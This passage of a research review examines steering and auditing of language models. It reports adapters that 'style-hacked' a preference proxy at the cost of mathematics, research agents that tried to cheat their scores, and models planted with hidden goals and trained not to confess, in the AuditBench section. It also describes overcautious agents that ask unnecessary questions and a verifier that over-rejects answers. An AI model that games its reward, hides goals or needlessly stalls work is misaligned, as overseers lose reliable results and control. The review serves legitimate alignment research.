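The objective didn't make the collapse in mathematics inevitable, because the fully fine-tuned 9B model kept its score. The problem isn't peculiar to steering either, because the fully fine-tuned 2B model lost nearly all of its mathematical ability. An earlier version of the 2B adapter, which used a different SAE and allowed feature scores to go below zero, had almost the same preference loss as the final version (2.60 compared with 2.58) but a much higher mathematics score (44.05 compared with 7.05).

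Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the trouble arose because training had no explicit penalty for moving far from the original model. Without one, they suggest, the adapter pushed style features to extreme values and overwrote the content. People might therefore prefer a weaker steering system, but it would also do much less of what they asked. The best fixed steering vector that Ferrao and colleagues tried on the 2B model lowered the preference loss only to 5.39.

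### What the adapter had changed

FSRL works through labelled features, so Ferrao and colleagues could look up what the adapter had been doing. They sorted the features into alignment features, such as those for ethics, safety and honesty, and style features, such as those for punctuation, lists and document structure. In the 9B model, the adapter cut the share of active features concerned with alignment from 19% to 9%, a fall of about 54%, and raised the share concerned with style from 12% to 42%, a rise of about 256%. The pattern was the same in the 2B model, where the alignment share fell by 44% and the style share rose by 155%.

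The fall in the share of alignment features doesn't by itself mean the model is less honest, because the category includes features for deception, violence and refusals.

A feature can also be active often without contributing much to the objective. To measure this contribution, Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's changes to one category of features at a time. In the 9B model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 2.67 without the changes to alignment features, and to 3.21 without the changes to style features, although there were fewer style features. Per feature, switching off the style changes raised the loss about 6 times as much as switching off the alignment changes at 9B, and about 37 times as much at 2B. The 9B ratio is somewhat uncertain. The published losses give 5.5, an appendix gives 4.8, and a worst-case allowance for mislabelled features lowers it to 3.1.

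Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking" because the adapter lowered the loss by exploiting the loss's sensitivity to presentation. I think the term fits the 2B model but is a little too simple for the 9B one. With steering switched off for features labelled as style or alignment, the 9B loss rose to 4.10, still far below the unsteered 6.09, so more than half of the improvement remained.

Part of the explanation may be that the labels are wrong. DeepSeek V3, a language model, assigned the categories from short descriptions that were themselves generated automatically. To check the labels, one of the researchers sorted 300 descriptions for each category and model without seeing DeepSeek V3's answers. Agreement ranged from 0.448 to 0.764, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For style at 9B, agreement was 0.461. The researcher marked 67 features as style, and DeepSeek V3 had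 found only 23 of them. Many style features probably ended up outside the style category, and if so, style as a whole mattered more than the experiment suggests.

Ferrao and colleagues also trained new adapters that couldn't change the style features. At 9B, this brought the mathematics score back to 18.57 and the win rate to 5.57%, both far below the unsteered model's. The preference loss was 2.62, still better than full fine-tuning. So the diagnosis was partly right, but after one way of lowering the loss without improving the replies was blocked, the adapters seem to have learned others.

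The adapter optimised a proxy that left out most of what makes a reply worth reading. It has no plans or intentions, and it didn't hide anything.

FSRL's design was fairly useful here because its controls let researchers form a specific hypothesis about the fault and test it. Full fine-tuning also destroyed the 2B model's mathematical ability, but it left no list of labelled changes to examine. The controls were less important for detecting the fault, since ordinary benchmarks revealed it and anyone who read a few replies would have noticed it too. A steering system that kept its target's prose readable while exploiting a subtler gap would be a harder test of whether interpretable controls are enough.

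### Rewards that come closer to the goal

An early prototype of FSRL, built at a hackathon, had a much better proxy. Its steerer read a tic-tac-toe board and adjusted 20 hand-picked features in Llama 3.1 8B, all associated with the numbers 1 to 9, which stood for the squares. The steerer gained points when the model made an optimal move and lost points when the move was weak, illegal or unreadable. Over 500 games as second player against a perfect opponent, the model's draw rate rose from 12.8% to 19.2%. A draw is the best possible result in these games, and a program can calculate the optimal move, so the proxy and the goal are nearly the same. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make a similar point about proving theorems that are stated precisely, when a sound proof checker decides success.

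This success doesn't show that an accurate reward is enough to make a steering system safe. A person had also chosen the 20 features out of thousands, which ruled out most of the ways the steerer could go wrong. It's also unclear whether the model got better at the game. In one position where square 7 was the best move, the steerer strongly raised a feature for the number seven, which looks more like choosing the move for the model than improving its play.

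For most tasks, nobody knows in advance which 20 features to allow. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) trains a policy that picks one feature out of about 16,000 to amplify at each token. The reward depends on the final output. For questions with a right answer, it is 1 if the model is correct and 0 if it isn't. For safety tests, it comes from a classifier that detects refusals.

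A steering system that aims at correct answers can raise a model's score mostly by fixing the format of its answers. On MMLU, where each question has four options, steering raised the 2B Gemma model's score from 52.06 to 55.37, but most of that gain came from formatting. In a separate comparison, restricting the unsteered model to the letters A to D gave 55.19, while the steered model scored 55.55.

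The safety result has a different problem, which is that the same classifier supplied the reward and scored the test. The score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, rose from 41.46 to 49.12, but Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the gain partly reflects optimisation against the evaluator. Amplifying a random feature raised the score to 45.35, and the very simple rule of amplifying whichever feature was most active raised it to 48.03, only about one point below the learned policy.

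Cho and colleagues also applied policies to tasks they hadn't been trained for. The MMLU policy lowered the GSM8K mathematics score by 10.31 points, but the GSM8K policy left MMLU almost unchanged, at +0.18. The HarmBench policy slightly improved results on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. (The size of the mathematics loss needs some caution, because its no-steering baseline is about 41%, against 54.62% for the unsteered model elsewhere in the paper.)

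They argue that dataset-specific shortcuts would have caused damage in both directions, so the uneven pattern suggests that the tasks share some internal computation. I don't find this very convincing. A policy that had mostly learned to make the model answer with a single letter would plausibly hurt long mathematical solutions, while a policy trained on long solutions might do little to a one-letter answer. Under either explanation, a steering system that helps with the task it is rewarded for can do real harm on another task.

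### Learning when to step in

The same difficulty arises when the steering system is itself a language model. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to supervise other agents as they searched for answers. It monitors their progress and intervenes through text, for instance by adding a note of guidance, without changing their activations. It is rewarded for the quality of the final answer.

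It is meant to correct goal drift, in which an agent puts a temporary subgoal ahead of the overall task. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a verifier assigned to check other agents' answers kept rejecting ones that were good enough, because it gave too much weight to admitting only answers beyond doubt. An overseer can fail in this way even when it was given a sensible goal, such as checking answers carefully.

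Without special training, the supervisor could also make results worse. It raised a single search agent's average score by 1.84 points, but it lowered a five-agent team's score by 1.04 points when it intervened on about a quarter of turns and by 7.14 points when it intervened at every handoff. Intervening at every handoff also increased the team's turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1, which suggests that the supervisor was often sending work back unnecessarily. After training on the reward, it raised the single agent's score by 6.66 points and the team's by 3.90 and 5.34 points in the two settings. It also raised the scores of three search agents built on models it hadn't trained with, by 5.92 to 15.78 points. This is fairly good evidence that a steering agent can learn something more general than how to exploit its training setup.

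Before writing anything, the supervisor estimates whether intervening is worthwhile. Shen and colleagues trained this estimate to rank moments by how much an intervention changes the outcome, whether for better or worse. Suppose a task would succeed half the time if left alone. At one moment, four possible notes would change the success rate to 10%, 10%, 50% and 50%, an average change of 20 points. At another, all four notes would raise it to 60%, an average change of 10 points. The training target ranks the first moment higher, even though none of the notes there would help. A separate part of the training teaches the supervisor to write notes that improve the outcome, and the overall results suggest that this usually compensates. Still, most people writing the objective in words wouldn't tell a supervisor to intervene where it has the most influence.

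Despite the average gain, scores on two of the three sets of simpler questions fell, by 3.6 and 2.3 points, when the trained supervisor intervened on about a quarter of the team's turns.

### Using several proxies at once

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a remedy for this kind of trade. People write many specific requirements instead of one proxy, each with its own scoring rule, situations and threshold for what is acceptable. The system's overall score is the proportion of requirements it violates. Once it meets a requirement, doing even better on it doesn't improve the score, so smoother driving on empty roads can't make up for hitting a pedestrian. People hold some requirements out of training to test whether the system has learned anything beyond the ones it trained on.

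Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that such a test can provide real assurance, but it may need to be large. The test estimates how much worse the system does on the whole range of requirements than on those it was trained on. Each failure is scored as the square of the amount by which the system misses the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an estimate that is within 0.1 of the truth 95% of the time, their simplest method needs 3,506 independently drawn requirements and about 70,000 test examples. An error of 0.1 is not small on this scale, because a system that missed every threshold by 0.3 would score only 0.09. A more elaborate method needs fewer examples. They acknowledge that neither method helps if the requirements leave out something that people care about.

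A smaller version of the idea already works reasonably well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in open models, including sycophancy and deception. The agents retrain their targets rather than steer activations, but they face the same problem with proxies. For each fault, they try to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score for each benchmark is the fraction of the distance to a perfect result that the method closes, and the overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 80% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero overall, although its arithmetic mean is 53%.

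Chen and colleagues also reject any method that clearly damages general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following, whatever its safety score. A check like this would have rejected FSRL's 9B adapter. Chen and colleagues hide one benchmark for each fault from the agents, and on all ten faults the highest-scoring method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. The researchers excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which monitoring found cheating, mostly attempts to raise the score without improving the method. The monitoring may have missed other cases.

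### Objectives in words

People increasingly give a steering system its objective in ordinary language. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce a steering vector from a written description of the desired behaviour and the target's activations. With thousands of training prompts, the network outperformed the best existing activation steering methods, even on prompts it hadn't seen, and did about as well as prompting the target. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes HyperSteer alongside FLAS, a method that learns which way to move an activation from its current position towards a concept given in words.

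A person can write and check a sentence far more easily than a preference dataset. But the network learned what such sentences mean from its training, so we still need to know what that training rewarded. Unlike FSRL, HyperSteer produces a single vector, with no list of labelled features to look up.

Instructions also leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. Someone who asks for Portuguese also wants the model to follow the rest of the request, but few people would think to say so. A reply can be in excellent Portuguese and still ignore a request for a four-line poem, so Tan and colleagues rated steered replies separately for how much Portuguese they contained and for how well they met the user's other requests, such as length, topic and format.

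A steering agent has more opportunity to misread an instruction because it also decides what counts as success. Suppose someone asks an agent to make a model less sycophantic. The agent finds a feature for agreement, suppresses it, and tests the model on 100 questions in which the user states a false belief. The model contradicts the user every time and scores 100%. On another 100 questions in which the user is right, it would contradict the user just as often and score zero. The agent plausibly but wrongly took "less sycophantic" to mean "less agreeable", and its test couldn't reveal the mistake because it relied on the same misreading.

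Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by writing a fairly precise briefing. Their briefing defines the fault as a specific behaviour (for sycophancy, giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth), names the benchmarks and the target's current scores, and sets firm rules. This works because people had already built good benchmarks for these faults. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. "Make the model's reasoning trustworthy" may well be one of them. Someone could give an agent that instruction, get a plausible result and have no reliable way to tell whether the agent had understood it.

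One partial safeguard is to have the agent explain its plan before it sees any results. Chen and colleagues require the agent to write a short paper for each method, setting out the training objective, the data and the reasons for the approach, and the agent can't revise it afterwards. An AI monitor checks that the code matches the paper. A human reader has to judge whether the paper matches what people wanted, and the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault, so there are roughly 150 papers to read per fault.

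## What an internal change does, and what its success proves

A steering system with a sensible goal still has to find a change that achieves it without damaging something else. People then have to decide what they can conclude about the target model from a successful change. Nobody has yet built the agent Barez proposes for correcting a medical model, but the proposal includes a fairly detailed plan for both tasks.

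### One edit, from complaint to verification

Suppose the medical model advises against surgery for a 72-year-old with strong vital signs and a localised condition. The doctor asks why, and the system explains that age was the main factor. The doctor says the model gives age too much weight and asks for a correction.

The agent has to turn this complaint into a goal it can test. In Barez's version, that goal is to reduce the influence of age on surgery recommendations while preserving legitimate clinical reasoning. The goal doesn't specify how much weight on age is too much, so the agent should ask the doctor when the instruction is ambiguous.

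The agent then proposes several edits. It could suppress the neurons that respond to age, weaken their connections to the components that make the decision, erase the association between age and risk, steer against age, or retrain the model on cases where age shouldn't decide the outcome. Suppressing the neurons might remove sound reasoning about age, and retraining might change many other behaviors, so the agent tests each edit on held-out cases. It records how often the edit fixes the problem and how much it changes related and unrelated abilities. The agent then shows the doctor its choice with a forecast of the effects. If the doctor approves, the agent changes the model's weights permanently.

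The forecast will probably be too optimistic if it comes from the same cases the agent used to choose the edit. Suppose five edits each fix 70% of cases in the long run, and the agent tries each on 50 cases. If their chance errors are independent, the edit that scores best will appear to fix about 77% on average. The doctor would need fresh cases to get a fair estimate.

After the edit, the agent tests the model on a diverse set of patients and on general benchmarks. It also checks whether the bias has returned through a stand-in, since the model might no longer use the stated age but still infer age from the date of birth. To detect this, the agent could compare the model's recommendations for pairs of records that state no age and differ only in date of birth. If the recommendations differ, the edit was too narrow.

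One proposed check is much weaker than these. Barez's system includes an investigator, a decoder in the style of LatentQA. In another example, the doctor wants the model to ignore hair colour. The agent adjusts the model's weights until the investigator answers "No" when asked whether hair colour influences the decision, then confirms the correction by asking the investigator the same question on test cases. But the edit was optimised to produce that answer, so it may have changed only what the investigator can detect. Comparing recommendations for patients who differ only in hair colour would be better evidence, because it doesn't involve the investigator.

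### Forecasting side effects

The doctor would rely on the agent's forecast of side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested whether easily computed statistics about a feature predict how cleanly it will steer. Duan added the direction of each of 300 SAE features in each of four models to the activation at a text's last token.

Duan measured stability, defined as how consistently this changed the model's next-word predictions across texts. Duan also measured collateral spread, the number of features in a later layer that moved by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the predictions. A feature that moves 40 later features with an effect of size 10 scores 4, as does one that moves 20 with an effect of size 5.

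The forecasts used only information available before steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours' and how strongly the feature favours particular output words. They ranked features by side effects better than a forecast based only on how often each feature is active. Their rank correlation with the measured side effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking, was higher by 0.39 in GPT-2-small, 0.42 in Pythia-70M and 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.19 in Gemma-2-2B.

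Duan then used new texts to compare the features with the best and worst forecasts. In Llama, the features with the best forecasts had about a quarter less collateral spread but weren't clearly more stable. In Pythia, they were more stable, with no clear difference in collateral spread. In GPT-2, they did better on both measures, while in Gemma the only significant gain was a 4% reduction in collateral spread. The most useful statistic also differed between models. An agent would therefore have to learn a new forecasting rule for each target by first steering a few hundred features and measuring the results.

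A good score on these measures doesn't guarantee a safe edit. Duan compared features using a version of stability that ignores sign, so a feature can count as stable even if it makes a word more likely in one text and less likely in another. Duan also counted collateral changes with a second SAE, which misses changes to anything outside its dictionary.

### The right strength can depend on the setting

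People usually choose a steering strength using single chat questions, but they may deploy the model as an agent that calls tools, reads the results and continues. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested a range of strengths in both settings for eight combinations of model and steering task. For each combination, Pinto fitted a curve and found the strength at its midpoint, where steering has half its full effect. The table shows four models that Pinto steered towards a behaviour. Only the ratios can be compared between models, because each model's strengths are on a different scale.

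| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.76 | 17.53 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.01 | 20.64 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,319.8 | 1,433.7 | 0.62 |

The steering directions still worked in agents, but the strength needed could differ a lot from chat. A strength chosen in chat would be too high for the Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma agents and probably too low for the Llama agent. The evidence that an agent may need more strength than chat is limited, because it comes from Llama alone and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero under a stricter rule for excluding very high strengths.

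Testing an internal change at only one strength can be misleading. For Qwen2.5-7B, the effect in the agent was about ten times the effect in chat at one strength and 0.84 times at another. This could easily happen if the agent starts responding at a lower strength than chat does, but the effect reaches nearly the same maximum in both.

Pinto also tried to predict the shift without measuring it. The chosen statistic had ranked the first five models perfectly. Pinto registered a prediction that Gemma would need more strength as an agent, but it needed 38% less.

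*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) has a similar but more encouraging result. A direction that controls whether a model calls a tool kept working on new tasks and interfaces, although the cross-domain tests reset its strength using separate examples from each new domain. For the medical model, this suggests testing steering in the clinic's software and at several strengths.

### Five names for one behaviour

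A steering direction may also change something other than what its name suggests. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tried to steer five traits of an agent built on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. For each trait, Yap wrote some prompts meant to bring it out and others meant to suppress it, then trained a probe, a simple linear predictor, to distinguish the two kinds of prompt using SAE features. Yap then converted the probe's weights back into the model's activation space to get the steering vector.

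Yap then ran the agent on 50 scenarios under 36 conditions, or 1,800 runs. The agent could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. The table shows how much each vector, applied at the same strength, changed four measures of behaviour. The changes are in standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally a large effect.

| Vector trained for | Never asking the user | Other tool calls | Number of turns | Share of calls that run code or write files |
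|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

All five vectors, including the one for deference, made the agent less likely to ask the user. The persistence vector made it take fewer turns. Yap concludes that all five mainly change the same disposition, the agent's tendency to act independently or defer to the user.

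This is a problem for forecasts based on geometry. In the opening section's example, steering towards Portuguese also raised politeness because the two directions overlapped. Yap's vectors have similar effects on behaviour but barely overlap. Their largest cosine similarity is 0.086 (1 would mean the same direction). Most of them act at different layers, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, but the vectors for tool use and risk-taking come from the same layer and are also nearly at right angles.

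The claim of a single disposition is less convincing for persistence and risk-taking. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the agent never asked the user anything, so runs in which the agent did nothing also counted. In the condition Yap reports as best for the risk-taking vector, the agent called no tools in 70% of runs, compared with 38% without steering. The vector's large effect on "autonomy" may therefore be partly due to the agent no longer doing the task. The results also come from one model and fairly crude measures.

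Yap's probes for risk-taking and tool use predicted their traits almost equally well, explaining 79.5% and 79.2% of the variation in the labels. Steering with the tool-use vector made the agent search the web far more often, while the risk-taking vector reduced questions to the user without producing other actions instead. If another AI system had chosen between the vectors by how well they predicted the traits, it would have had almost no reason to prefer the tool-use vector, which was the one that worked.

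### When the model returns to its task

A model may also stop following the steering partway through a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering the models towards unrelated concepts. They set the steering strength for each concept so that first attempts would average 30 out of 100 for relevance. An AI judge looked for replies in which the model explicitly started again and improved on its first attempt.

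Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8% of 4,877 steered replies, and the four smaller models in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart. In one example, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama about probability while steering it towards body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation. The steering was still on, and the new answer included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law from optics.

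The evidence mostly suggests that Llama restarted its answer largely in reaction to the off-topic text it had already written, rather than because it sensed interference in its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic reply, it corrected itself 7 to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2 to 3% for a steered model in the same test. It is harder to explain why Llama stayed on topic afterwards. Under the same steering, text that followed a natural correction improved about twice as much as text that followed an equally long on-topic opening.

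McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same behaviour could interfere with beneficial steering. How often it would is unclear, because they deliberately used steering that was irrelevant to the question. A medical model steered to give age less weight would still write what looked like medical advice, so it might be less likely to start again. They also would not have counted recoveries that the model didn't announce. A test of the edit should therefore examine complete replies, since the steering may affect the beginning and the end to different degrees.

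### A successful edit with the wrong explanation

A successful edit is weaker evidence for the explanation behind it than Barez suggests. Barez argues that "intervention outcomes are ground truth for interpretability quality", meaning that if an edit based on an explanation fixes the problem, the explanation was correct. The argument has some force, because interventions can reveal what observation misses. From observation alone, Yap's risk-taking probe would have looked as good as the tool-use probe, and only steering revealed the difference.

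Barez's example of the risk detector that looks like an age detector shows why. In the invented numbers below, being older lowers the model's rate of recommending surgery by 30 percentage points, and having many risk factors lowers it by 40.

| Patient | Before | Remove age effect | Remove risk effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, few risk factors | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Younger, many risk factors | 50% | 50% | 90% |
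| Older, few risk factors | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Older, many risk factors | 20% | 50% | 60% |

Suppose the held-out cases contain only younger patients with few risk factors and older patients with many, since age and risk often go together. The gap between younger and older patients starts at 70 points. Removing the age effect reduces it to 40, but removing the risk effect reduces it to 30. The agent would wrongly remove the risk effect because that edit scored better, and the model would then recommend surgery to nearly all younger patients with serious risk factors.

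Barez proposes testing components on the missing kinds of patient, young people with many risk factors and old people with few. This should catch the mistake, but only if the agent thinks of risk as a possible explanation.

Something similar happened in an experiment reported in *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026), which studied agents that ask unnecessary questions. A typical request was to ship the draft addressed to Sam when the workspace contained only one such draft. The agent could act or ask one question, and the models studied most closely asked on 84 to 90% of unambiguous requests. Despite the paper's title, a fixed program that knew the right answer supplied the interventions. Human annotators later agreed closely with its verdicts.

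Zavattari and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a model was about to ask, which gave them a "behaviour direction". They then moved the activation along this direction to a value typical of cases where the model had acted. As a control, they found a "style direction" by comparing activations under instructions to always ask and never ask. They meant it to capture the form of the reply but not whether the request was ambiguous.

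On Qwen2.5-3B, the behaviour direction turned 15 of 74 unnecessary questions into actions, and the style direction turned 5. On Gemma-2-2B, the behaviour direction turned 9 of 76 unnecessary questions into actions, and the control turned all 76.

The control also won in a more realistic test. Here the system steered only when one probe indicated that the request was clear and another that the model was about to ask. Zavattari and colleagues measured the burden on a simulated supervisor:

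burden = (W + 2I) / N

N is the number of episodes, W is the number the supervisor watched, and I is the number of watched episodes that needed an intervention. If the supervisor watches 80 of 200 episodes and intervenes in 60, the burden is 1.0. On Gemma, steering along the behaviour direction reduced the burden by 63%, and steering along the style direction reduced it by 89%.

If Zavattari and colleagues had tested only the behaviour direction, a 63% reduction would have looked like good evidence that they had found what makes Gemma ask. The control made that explanation much less convincing. It doesn't show that the explanation was entirely wrong, because the two directions overlap considerably on Gemma, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The style direction may also have moved the activations further, but the researchers didn't record how far each direction moved them. The Gemma comparison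 also comes from a single run.

A search for a cleaner explanation with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) found ten features that predicted Gemma's choice almost perfectly. But changing them turned only 7 of 78 questions into actions, and also moved the activations a long way along the style direction. Changing features specific to the behaviour direction turned no questions into actions.

An internal fix can work even when the cause is outside the model. Zavattari and colleagues first studied agents that, in 45 to 67% of episodes, asked a question, received the answer and then asked the same question again. The problem disappeared in both models they retested once the software showed the agent its earlier question. Training the agent never to repeat a question would also have reduced the repetition, and might have convinced people that the fault was in the model's weights.

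### Controls, repetition and predictions

The best reply to this criticism is that it applies only to badly designed experiments. Researchers who compare an edit with good controls, repeat it and predict the result beforehand can learn much more than whether the fault went away.

The same study supports this reply. Zavattari and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen three times with fresh data. Steering along the behaviour direction reduced the burden by 73%, 91% and 87%, while the style direction had little effect under the same conditions. These results are decent evidence that the behaviour direction matters on Qwen. The random directions are a weaker control than they sound, because the procedure moved activations only slightly along them and so couldn't show what an equally large random push would do.

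Interventions also ruled out the explanation that the models asked for clarification because they thought the request was ambiguous. In four of the five models, a probe showed that they represented clear requests as clear even when they asked. In the two models where Zavattari and colleagues altered this representation, the decision whether to ask almost never changed. An agent that tried to improve these models' recognition of ambiguity would probably have been trying to fix an ability that already worked.

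Predictions made before the experiments were useful mainly because they were wrong. Zavattari and colleagues wanted to make the correction permanent, so they retrained either all of a model's layers or only those where steering had worked. On Qwen, retraining only those layers met every requirement on all three runs, while retraining all the layers made the model ask too rarely when a question was needed. On Gemma, the restricted version failed badly. The model acted on all 100 clear requests, which would look like perfect success on its own, but it also acted on all 100 ambiguous ones, when it should have asked a question.

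The team suspected that restricted edits would work when the behaviour and style directions were nearly unrelated, as on Qwen. It recorded a prediction for OLMo-3 in its notes, and the prediction was wrong. The team then wrote down a revised rule based on how deep in the model the relevant layers were. The two rules made opposite predictions for Phi-4, and both were wrong. The team didn't fit a third rule. Nobody outside the team registered the predictions, so readers have to take its word for when it made them.

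These failures count against Barez's claim in another way, because steering at the chosen layers had changed the decision in all five models, but a permanent edit to those layers worked reliably in only one. An edit can fail even where steering succeeds, so its failure doesn't show that the agent looked in the wrong place. The study covers only five small or medium-sized models in a very simple environment, and eight other candidates were unsuitable. Still, it seems enough to reject the idea that an intervention's outcome settles whether the explanation behind it was right.

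For the medical model, a useful prediction would specify which recommendations should change, by roughly how much, and which should stay the same. The doctor could then compare the result with the prediction. Planting a defect in the model would allow a stricter test, because people would already know the cause of the problem.

### Whether a prompt would do

All this checking is worthwhile only if internal control offers something that a prompt doesn't. The main evidence against this comes from AxBench (Wu et al., January 2025), which tests whether a method can make a model include a concept, such as baseball, while following an instruction, such as writing a poem. In the prompting version, another language model writes an instruction to include the concept. AxBench found that prompting was much more effective than SAE steering, which also did worse than other simple methods.

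*Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal from May 2026, argues that the benchmark used poorly chosen features. It selects features using texts that people have labelled by subject. For each feature, it calculates the share of a text's tokens on which the feature is active and checks how well that share predicts the label. A good baseball feature should be active on most texts about baseball and on few others. With features chosen this way, SAE steering performed close to LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the model's weights.

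So the original result partly reflected bad labels, which matters for any agent that relies on them. Prompting still worked better, though the rebuttal suggests that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train language models to follow instructions. This is a reasonable point about the science of SAEs, but it's largely irrelevant to someone who wants a model to mention baseball. Anyone can also read a prompt, and using one doesn't require a second AI system with access to the model's internals.

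Steering can help when a model doesn't follow a sensible instruction. When Zavattari and colleagues told Qwen not to ask unnecessary questions, supervisor interventions rose on every run, from 67 to 80, 65 to 66 and 72 to 82. Steering reduced them to 9, 0 and 2. This is a real advantage, although they tried only one simple instruction, and a better prompt might have worked. Steering also made the model act on a few more of the ambiguous requests that it should have asked about.

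For most purposes, the benefits of internal control haven't been shown to justify its added risk, which includes failures as severe as FSRL's collapse in mathematics. It is easier to justify for stubborn faults. Zavattari and colleagues suggest trying fixes roughly in order of cost and reversibility, first changing what the model sees, then changing its prompt, then steering it only when a probe detects the fault, and finally editing its weights.

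Barez prefers permanent edits over prompts because prompts are temporary and easy to override, while a permanent edit could let one doctor's correction help every later patient. A mistaken edit could also affect all of those patients, so before approving one, the doctor should at least know that a prompt failed to fix the problem and that a temporary version of the edit worked on new cases in the clinic's own software.

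## How to test a steering system

A doctor could check one edit to a medical model with new cases and a few control patients. A steering agent that made thousands of edits would need a track record good enough for people to stop checking most of them. The record would have to show that the agent finds real faults, leaves sound models alone, accurately reports what it did, and works the same way when nobody will check.

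Most of the published evidence comes from auditing agents, which look for faults in a model but don't repair them. This evidence is still relevant to steering, because an agent that misdiagnoses a fault will edit the wrong thing.

### Planted defects

Nobody knows every fault in an ordinary model, so nobody can say what share of them an auditor has found. Researchers get around this by planting a fault in a model during training, without telling the auditor what it is, and counting how often the auditor finds it.

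Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) gave human teams this kind of test, using a model with a hidden goal. In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent found the goal in 13% of single runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

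Pooling ten independent runs that each succeed 13% of the time would produce at least one success about 75% of the time, but a person or system still has to identify the right answer among the wrong ones. Runs that fixate on the same early guess aren't independent, so the 75% figure doesn't apply to them.

At these rates, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. If one model in ten had a hidden goal, an unsuccessful pooled search would lower the probability for the searched model only from 10% to about 6%, even if the agent never raised a false alarm. The remaining probability may be higher than 6%, because Anthropic had used the same challenge to develop the agent, which may have inflated its success rate.

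Anthropic's two other agents had easier jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with each target and brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A steering agent that starts from a doctor's specific complaint has a task closer to the test-writing job, while one told to find and fix whatever is wrong is closer to the 13% case.

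### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recall that three of four human teams found the hidden goal in an earlier exercise. A team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer, but an agent can start afresh every time. The researchers therefore built a much larger set of targets for agents, mainly from Llama 3.3 70B.

Each target model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in some models by training them on example conversations, and in others by training them on invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder method on some and a stronger one on others. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

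The auditing agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each attempt, it listed ten suspected behaviours, and the attempt succeeded if an AI classifier judged any of them correct. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each tool, for a total of 896 per tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A helper model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
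| A helper model that gets the target to write many user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes many openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Replies steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't need access to the target's internals. Steering the target towards honesty made the audit considerably worse, because steered models often reported misalignment they didn't have and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

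That result depended on the steering vector. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a new honesty vector, extracted from different data and applied differently. The agent found 83 to 91% of behaviours with the new vector, 35 to 39% with the original and 42 to 44% without steering. The comparison covers only models that had learned their behaviour from documents, and these models were generally easier to audit.

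The training method made a large difference. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but 22.2% on those trained on conversations and given the stronger training. On this hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is most like a model whose misalignment arose by accident, so a steering agent's score on one kind of planted defect is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

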